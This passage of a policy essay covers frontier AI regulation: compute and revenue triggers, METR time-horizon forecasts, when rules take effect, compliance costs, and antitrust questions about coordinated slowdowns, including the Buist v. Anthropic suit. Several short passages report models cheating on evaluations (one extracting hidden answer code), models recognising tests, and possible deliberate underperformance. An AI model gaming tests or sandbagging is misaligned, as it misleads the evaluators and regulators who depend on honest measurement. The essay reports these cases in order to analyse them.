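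A threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute would adjust automatically and cover about 15 new models a year. That would suit a regulator with limited staff. At the AI Office, 40 of 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. But a single company could raise such a threshold sharply. Before Grok-3, the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25, and only six of the 25 models with a compute figure are above that. One developer's training run would have exempted most of its rivals, though their models would have been no safer than before. A relative threshold makes sense if the newest capabilities are the main danger, because society has had time to adapt to the older ones. It makes less sense for a capability such as helping someone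 build a biological weapon, which does not become safer when a rival trains a larger model.

A trigger based on capability, such as performance on tests of dangerous skills or a model's time horizon (the length of task it can complete), would address the danger more directly. Heim and Koessler object that regulators need to identify models early and cheaply, while capability tests are difficult and come only after much of the training. Developers would also have a reason to test less thoroughly or to make a model perform badly on the tests. Heim and Koessler would therefore keep computation as the first filter and use capability tests to decide what a developer has to do.

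A revenue trigger would apply to a company rather than to a single model. Accountants already check revenue, and a developer could not avoid the rule by distilling a model or ending a training run early. The rule could also cover models used only internally. Lawmakers more often use revenue limits to exempt small firms, and a revenue trigger would likewise miss a well-funded start-up with a powerful model and no sales. It would also cover large companies whose models are harmless. A rule that applied to any developer above either a revenue limit or a compute threshold would cover the start-up if it used a large training run, and the large company if it relied on distillation. A small company with a distilled model could still fall below both limits, so regulators would need capability tests to find it.

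## Capability forecasts and the timing of rules

Lawmakers have to decide when a rule starts and which models it covers, and both decisions depend on how capable models will be by then. Many forecasts extrapolate from the time horizon, a measure published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

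### From test results to a doubling time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. It then runs a model six times on each task, checks for cheating and fits a logistic curve, which can take the form

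chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those figures imply a k of about 0.58, so the model should succeed at about 71% of one-hour tasks and 22% of 40-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long a model can work unattended.

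METR estimates doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-5 had one of 214 minutes in August 2025. That 61-fold rise is 5.9 doublings in 29 months, or one every 4.9 months. METR (2026) fitted lines through more models in its January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, and got doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

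METR prefers an exponential trend because it fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend did, but that comparison leaves out most of the recent, faster growth.

### Why the newest models are hard to measure

METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November and used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

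A curve can locate a model's time horizon only if the model fails enough of the tasks. The January suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of those. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

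The trend line for AI time horizons could still be straight even if capability has not grown steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI models than two-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the doublings since GPT-4 required relatively little improvement in capability.

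Cheating also makes a model's horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored runs in which the model cheated.

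Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. A logistic curve through these figures, taking the middle of each range as the task length, puts the 50% horizon (the length at which agents complete half of tasks) at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon doubled about every five months but remained far short of a work week.

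In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at 80% success instead. He puts that horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's work, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and argues that it is growing much more slowly than the forecasts predict. The same rough curves support this, giving about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Two points for each month are thin evidence, and the mix of tasks may have changed. But if the pattern is real, models are getting better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones, and a rule's timing depends on which of these matters to regulators.

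### What 24 months do to a forecast

Suppose a law takes 24 months to enact and the best model has a 12-hour horizon when drafting starts. If the horizon doubles every D months, it reaches 12 × 2^(24/D) hours by the time the law applies.

| Doubling time | Growth in 24 months | Horizon when the law applies | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | 129 hours | 3 |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 768 hours | 19 |
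| 3.6 months | 102-fold | 1,219 hours | 30 |
| 89 days | about 300-fold | about 3,600 hours | 90 |

Lawmakers may want a law in force before AI models can do tasks that take a person a month, or 160 working hours. They have 15 months if the length of tasks models can do doubles every four months, and 26 months if it doubles every seven. A law that takes 24 months to come into force would be nine months late at the faster rate and two months early at the slower one.

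Uncertainty about the starting point can matter more than uncertainty about the doubling time. METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, while replacing a seven-month doubling with a four-month one changes the forecast by a factor of six. METR's longer tasks should narrow the interval for later models, but no set of tasks can show whether the trend will last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, written after the January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizeable share of computing spending. The slowdown had not appeared by November, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

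### Different dates for different things

The AI Futures Project's forecasts include a date for AI that can fully automate AI research. Its November 2026 update apparently puts the chance of this happening in 2027 above 50%, judging from *Quickly, There's No Time*, in which the commentator Zvi disagrees with the group and puts it below 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to such AI existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slows development down.

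The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a good forecasting record, uses a more demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert's date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. In July 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for a "first general AI system", which must also be able to assemble a model car.

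These definitions explain only part of the gap. An expert could expect AI to automate AI research in 2027 and every office job only in 2050, but that leaves 23 years between the two. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts allow no more than 18 months for the whole takeoff. The main disagreement is therefore about how much automated research speeds up everything else.

The best evidence on that comes from an 11-week investigation at Anthropic that METR published in November, after the Institute's survey. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the finding that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain. It also warned that its index covers easily checked tasks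 and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

### The record so far

Experts have tended to underestimate how well models will do on tests, as the Forecasting Research Institute has said of its own panel. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on a corrected version. Once models score this high, a test can no longer measure how much they are improving. Forecasts of AI's effect on research have also been too low. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor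 of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, by contrast, overestimated progress at first. It predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, by the end of August 2025. The best score that month was about 75%, according to a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Another commenter read the scenario's steepest curve as predicting an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, meaning that models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

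But by Naam's reading of METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026. The forecast was therefore off by a factor of nine on the level but by only a few months on the date. Zvi now judges that the measured speed-up in research is several months ahead of the scenario. A regulator who discarded the forecast in late 2025 because progress was running behind it would have been proved wrong within a year.

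### How a forecast changes the race

In the two-developer game, a developer that moved fast while its rival was careful gained 2 and lost c. Suppose c is 1 and the developer loses it today, through accidents and lost trust, while the gain arrives in T years. If developers discount the future at 10% a year, the gain is worth 2e^(−0.1T) today.

If the prize is ten years away, the gain is worth 0.74 today. This is less than c, so two developers that trust each other stay careful. If the prize is two years away, the gain is worth 1.64 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes at about seven years, so shortening the forecast from ten years to two can turn a problem of trust into one that needs a penalty. A nearer prize also turns a long race into a short one in Han and colleagues' model. However, if the danger arrives with the prize, discounting shrinks both equally and the date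 makes no difference.

Developers act on when they expect a capability to arrive, so publishing a forecast can speed up a race. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) says that chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments, though METR's chart does not measure that. Evidence about methods can also speed up rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

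Forecasts of fast progress can also encourage caution. After METR's report, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms that perceive more danger are more willing to slow down. A forecast of fast progress raises both expected profit and expected danger, and nobody has measured which influences company boards more.

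### Fixed dates, triggers and scheduled reviews

With a fixed date, companies know exactly when they must be ready, and no developer can delay the rule by performing badly on a test. But any error in the forecast becomes an error in the date, which in the example above ranged from two months early to nine months late. A fixed date also gives developers a reason to finish training or release a model just before the rule starts, unless the rule covers existing models too.

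A trigger tied to a measured capability still needs a forecast, but only for the shorter period it takes to put safeguards in place. If a regulator wants safeguards ready at a horizon of 160 hours and developers need six months to build them, the trigger should be 160/2^(6/D) hours, where D is the doubling time in months. That is 57 hours for a four-month doubling time and 88 hours for a seven-month one. If the regulator assumes seven months and the actual doubling time is four, the safeguards arrive less than three months late, instead of nine.

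Anthropic's own rules show how hard it can be to tell whether a capability threshold has been reached. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has promised stronger security and internal monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said its models had not reached that threshold. METR's estimate of the speedup for October was about twofold, with a range from 1.3 to 3, so the company could be on either side. A law with this kind of trigger has to specify what happens when the range includes the threshold. The duties could start when the top of the range passes the threshold, which would sometimes be too early, or when the bottom passes it, which could leave a dangerous model uncovered for months.

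Measuring also takes time. A normal METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and the Anthropic investigation took 11 weeks. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about half in that time.

Under a scheduled review, the regulator looks at the evidence at set intervals and adjusts the rule. This lets the regulator replace tests as they stop being useful. But if the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews and nearly threefold between six-monthly ones. Each review also gives companies another chance to lobby for delay.

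The three methods work better together. A legislature could pass the duties now, have them start when a model reaches the trigger or on a final date, whichever comes first, and require the regulator to review the tests every six months. The final date limits the harm if the measure fails, while the trigger protects against faster progress than expected. If progress slows, developers may have to comply before the danger is real, so the regulator should have the power to postpone the final date on the basis of published evidence.

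### Who controls the measure

Developers mostly want high scores today, because these attract customers and investors. If high scores triggered rules, developers would want low ones, as Heim and Koessler warned, and they have several ways to affect the result.

A model's test score depends partly on the harness, the software through which it takes the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a neutral harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A rule triggered by a score of 80% would have applied to the model only if it was tested with the second harness. Regulators could require a developer to report the best result that either it or an outside tester has achieved.

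A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi reports that OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, and he worries that models could deliberately underperform. OpenAI itself classified the model as the first it had released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but a law should not leave the decision to the company that has to bear the consequences.

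Developers also control access to their models and to evidence about them. METR's main chart covers public models, but Anthropic had three internal models more capable than any it had released. Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could redact METR's report on its research. A regulator would need a legal right to test internal models and see all the evidence, even if it withheld some from competitors.

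The choice of measure also leaves room for influence. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model has had only its initial training. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to fake if the test text stays secret, but a base model's score would not reflect what the model gains from later training.

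Even a neutral tester can accidentally change whether a model crosses a threshold. When METR changed its tasks in January, GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. A law that refers to a time horizon therefore has to specify the test version and how to convert results when the tasks change.

### Official use of these forecasts

Public bodies have mostly used such trends as background. According to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR's chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review commissioned by governments. The UK government's AI Security Institute went further in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), giving a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. Neither the report nor the institute's publication creates a legal duty, and no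 law seems to impose one when AI reaches a stated time horizon. OpenAI argues that governments should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. This would give regulators comparable figures from several companies, which they would need before writing a trigger into law.

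## Compliance costs, antitrust and market entry

A rule can change the number of developers as well as their behaviour. Much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a developer's size, so it burdens small firms most. Developers could avoid this cost by agreeing among themselves to slow down, but US antitrust law may forbid that.

### How a fixed cost can remove a competitor

In the standard economic model of entry, firms join a market until one more could not cover its fixed cost. Suppose identical firms sell the same AI service, and the most any customer would pay is 12 above the cost of supplying one unit. Each extra unit sold lowers the price by 1. A firm that sells q units gains the markup (price minus unit cost) by selling one more, but loses 1 on each unit it already sells, so it expands until the markup equals q. With n firms each selling q units, the markup is 12 − nq, so q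 = 12/(n + 1). Each firm therefore earns q², or (12/(n + 1))², before fixed costs.

If the fixed cost is 9, the market supports three firms. Each earns exactly 9 before paying it, and a fourth firm would reduce that to 5.76. A rule with a compliance cost of 7 raises the fixed cost to 16. Each firm can earn that much only if there are two in the market, so one leaves and the markup rises from 3 to 4.

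| Case | Firms | Markup | Profit per firm after fixed costs | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3 | 3 | 0 | 40.5 |
| Compliance cost of 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| Compliance cost of 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 32 |
| Compliance cost of 7, and demand rises from 12 to 16 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 72 |

The last column is the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. With a compliance cost of 7, customers lose 8.5, so the rule is worth having only if it prevents at least that much harm. The first three rows leave out this benefit and assume that a safety standard doesn't make customers value the product more. If the rule makes customers trust the product enough to raise demand by a third, as in the last row, all three firms stay.

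The example also depends on the third firm only just breaking even, so that even a tiny compliance cost drives it out. If the original fixed cost were 6, three firms would still enter, each would make a profit of 3, and a compliance cost of up to 3 would drive nobody out. To predict exits, a regulator therefore needs to know both what the rule costs and how close the weakest developer is to leaving. The effect of an exit on safety is a separate question, on which the static race models give conflicting results.

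### What the rules cost and who pays

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act came with cost estimates for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not for frontier models. For an average system priced at €170,000, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the price.

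Costs are higher for a company that doesn't already have a quality management system. The study behind the Commission's figures, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it costs about €71,000 a year. The set-up cost is 19% to 33% of annual revenue for a company with sales of €1 million, and about 0.03% or less for one with sales of €1 billion.

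California and New York have tried to spare smaller companies the heaviest duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to use similar limits, and that law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

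If a large developer needed 20 extra staff to comply, at $400,000 each, it would spend $8 million. That is 1.6% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.04% for one with revenue of $20 billion. It would be 8% for a start-up with revenue of $100 million, but a company that size is exempt from most of the work. Frontier developers spend far more than $8 million on training, so exits like the one in the entry model look unlikely among them.

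A revenue limit makes compliance costs jump when a company crosses it. At a 20% profit margin, a company needs $40 million of extra revenue to cover $8 million in compliance costs, so one just below a $500 million limit would have to grow past $540 million before it gained anything. Few companies would turn away customers for that reason, but some might delay a merger. Overlapping state rules could matter more. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. Each additional state adds little cost if it accepts the same plans and reports, but the fixed cost grows with every state that requires different audits or documents.

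### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

A demanding rule that covers nearly everyone can shift market share from small firms to large ones, as happened after Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators had watched most closely.

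Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which covers 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store. They attribute the exit of about a third of the apps to GDPR, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of demand and entry, they estimate that the law reduced the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run, not counting the value of better privacy.

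These results don't transfer directly to frontier AI, because the GDPR has no general exemption for companies with low revenue and an app costs a tiny fraction as much to build as a frontier model. But in the first study, small suppliers lost business because their customers dropped them, perhaps to reduce their own legal risk, and the entry model leaves out this effect. A bank that buys an AI model may likewise prefer a developer that has to meet the full standard, so an exempt start-up could save the compliance cost but lose the sale. Regulators could offset this by letting small developers opt in to a low-cost version of the same checks.

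### Whether large developers want rules to keep rivals out

David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, accused Anthropic that October of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to serve its own interests. He also blamed the company for state rules that he said were harming start-ups. In September 2026, after leading developers called for a slower pace, he warned of a duopoly and a pretext for a cartel, according to *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026).

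In the entry model, whether capture is profitable depends on the size of the compliance cost. A cost of 7 gains the surviving firms nothing, because it uses up everything they earn from having one fewer rival. A cost of 1 also removes the third firm but leaves each survivor with a profit of 6. A company that wanted to exclude competitors would therefore lobby for a rule that is cheap for itself but just expensive enough to deter the next entrant, with no exemption for small firms.

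Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is similarly suspicious of companies that seek both regulation and permission to coordinate. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September, as quoted in a legal briefing on Mondaq. The same model supports his concern. If firms could legally agree to restrict output, they would raise the markup to 6 and share earnings of 36 before fixed costs. With a fixed cost of 9 per firm, new firms would enter until there were four, each earning 9 and making no profit. If a rule raised the fixed cost to 16, only two firms could enter, and each would make a profit of 2.

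Developers may also support a common rule without wishing to exclude anyone, because it removes the penalty for being careful alone. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, such a rule raises each developer's payoff from 5 to 6, so each would give up as much as 1 to have it, even if no competitor left the market.

The details of the rules a company supports can help distinguish the two motives. A developer trying to escape a race needs the rule to cover its closest rivals and has little reason to care whether it covers small firms, while one trying to prevent entry wants small firms included. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which exempts start-ups from most of its duties, so the endorsement is weak evidence for Sacks's charge. It doesn't prove public spirit either, because Anthropic had already published a safety framework of the kind the law requires, and complying probably cost it less than it cost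 a competitor that had to write one.

### Why a joint slowdown can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Under the per se rule, courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering any justification. For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

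A slowdown differs from an ordinary limit on output because developers could delay their next models and still sell unlimited access to the current ones. But customers would get better products later than they would have otherwise. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that a court could treat a limit on the quantity, quality or pace of production as an output restriction. A European precedent is the European Commission's 2021 decision to fine BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. That agreement's aim was the opposite of a safety slowdown's, but both involve rivals agreeing on how far to develop a technology.

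The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the slowdown. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, compares three versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This raises little concern, because Section 1 requires an agreement.
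- Each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's products.
- The developers formally agree to pause together. A court might condemn this under the per se rule.

Felstead points out that commitment, notification, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to work, but also prove that an agreement exists. Avoiding such proof conflicts directly with the lesson of the race models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a slower pace when each soon finds out whether the other is cheating, and price-fixing cartels hold together for the same reason. Firms are safest in court if each decides alone, but they then have the least assurance about what their rivals will do.

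Good intentions may not protect an agreement between companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and an industry cannot argue otherwise. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. Even so, a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages before they approve an agreement.

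A law that required developers to stop at a specified level of capability would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a legal requirement is not a conspiracy. A limit set by a legislature can therefore have the same economic effect as one the companies agree on among themselves, but a different legal status.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in federal court in California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent other subscribers across the country. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that a joint slowdown would reduce the value of these subscriptions. They are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged coordination.

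In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), Stan explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay that proposed pacing and acknowledged that some conversations between companies would need an antitrust waiver. According to the plaintiffs, the leaders of the other three companies accepted his proposal the same day. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

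According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs date the coordination to July, when leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement describes a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. The plaintiffs treat it as background to a cartel, though a developer could sign it simply to ask for regulation. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. US law generally protects such lobbying even when the resulting rule would reduce competition.

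The plaintiffs object to private companies deciding together whether to slow development. They accept that a slowdown may be necessary and do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. This narrows the dispute to whether the public statements amount to an agreement and whether that agreement restrained trade. Musk's reply to the essay, for example, was "Dario is right", which doesn't commit SpaceXAI to any date or limit. The reported work between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could matter more, depending on what they discussed.

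The case is still at an early stage. In October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempts to separate itself from the other defendants and to use arbitration (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). By 16 November, the judge had refused the separation (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). The ruling was procedural and does not show whether the judge thinks a slowdown would be illegal.

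### What antitrust officials have said

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The officials who have commented publicly doubt that the companies need one. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. Two officials from the Biden administration largely agreed. Former FTC chair Lina Khan said that existing laws cover dangerous products, and Jonathan Kanter, who held Woodward's post, said that companies don't have to coordinate to make their products safe.

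None of these officials has approved an agreement on speed. Kanter said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, but by the Mondaq briefing's interpretation, he distinguished sharing information about threats from conduct that enforcers would regard as a cartel. Ferguson also questioned the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

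The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance on collaboration between competitors. It and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on the subject in December 2024, then opened a public inquiry in February 2026 into whether to replace them. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, which states the department's view of a particular plan. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would be useful. One argued that standards bodies could deal with safety under existing law, while another warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harm competition.

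Guidance would reassure developers less than an exemption would. Guidance describes what federal agencies intend to do, but a private plaintiff or a state attorney general can still sue. A court might find the agencies' view persuasive but would not have to follow it. The plaintiffs in *Buist* could therefore continue their case even if the Justice Department approved of everything the companies had done.

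### Sharing a danger and agreeing on a date

The clearest legal model for safety cooperation is the sharing of information about cyberattacks. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of technical threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Companies could tell each other how to recognise an attack and defend against it, but the statement did not cover exchanges about prices, output or business plans. In 2015, Congress added an explicit antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information.

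Much AI safety work fits this pattern. If one developer finds that a certain prompt makes its model give instructions for a weapon and warns its rivals, each of them can fix its own model and decide for itself whether to delay a release. If the developers instead promise one another that nobody will release a model until all of them have fixed the fault, they have agreed on a release date. That promise might prevent more harm, because a developer can take time to fix the fault without fearing that it will lose customers to one that doesn't. But it also removes competition over timing, which an antitrust court would examine.

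A developer's test results for an unreleased model are harder to classify because they may alert rivals to a danger and also reveal how close the developer is to a launch. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in a 2025 joint exercise. An embedded evaluator could avoid this problem because, as Holland & Knight observe, a company can invite one in without coordinating with anyone.

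Existing antitrust law protects developers that do research together better than developers that agree to delay their work. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying research projects by the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress extend the act to temporary limits that respond to a specific, demonstrated risk. This extension would cover a pause after a failed test much more easily than a general agreement to develop at half speed.

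### What a race model could add to such a case

US courts do not infer an agreement just because competitors behave alike. Plaintiffs need further evidence, such as conduct that would have been against a company's own interest without an agreement. A race model could help identify such conduct. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing example, a slowdown by the leader would not suggest collusion at hazards above 0.15 a year, because the leader does better by waiting whatever its rival does. Between 0.10 and 0.15, a slowdown looks more suspicious, although firms could reach the same result without an agreement by watching each other. Below 0.10, a joint slowdown would need some other explanation.

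A race model could also describe what would have happened without the alleged agreement, which a court needs to know to calculate damages. Suppose the slowdown delayed a better AI model by six months, and that AI model would have been worth $5 a month more to each subscriber. Each subscriber would have lost $30, and ten million subscribers would have lost $300 million, or $900 million once damages are tripled. A race model can estimate the delay, but the $5 has to come from evidence about customers.

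Gan's results could help either side in an antitrust case. His common rule maximises the developers' joint profit, and a plaintiff could argue that cartels do the same. The companies could reply that the extra profit in his model comes from a lower chance of catastrophe, not from higher prices. An economist could separate these two sources of profit by calculating what the companies would gain from a slowdown if there were no chance of catastrophe. In Gan's model they would lose, because delay would only postpone their profits. But the model has no product prices, so an economist would need to add a market like the one in the entry model to find out whether slower development also let companies charge more.

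Even a convincing result of this kind might not count in the companies' favour. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, told the agencies' inquiry that the central question is whether a collaboration harms consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A race model mostly measures a danger to everyone, including people who never use the product. One expert who answered the Chamber of Commerce argued that the *Professional Engineers* decision may prevent courts from weighing benefits unrelated to competition against harm to competition. The Institute for Law & AI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* notes that the Supreme Court has been more flexible with some professional standards that correct a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge quality. But those standards must not directly affect price or output, and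 a limit on development speed arguably does.

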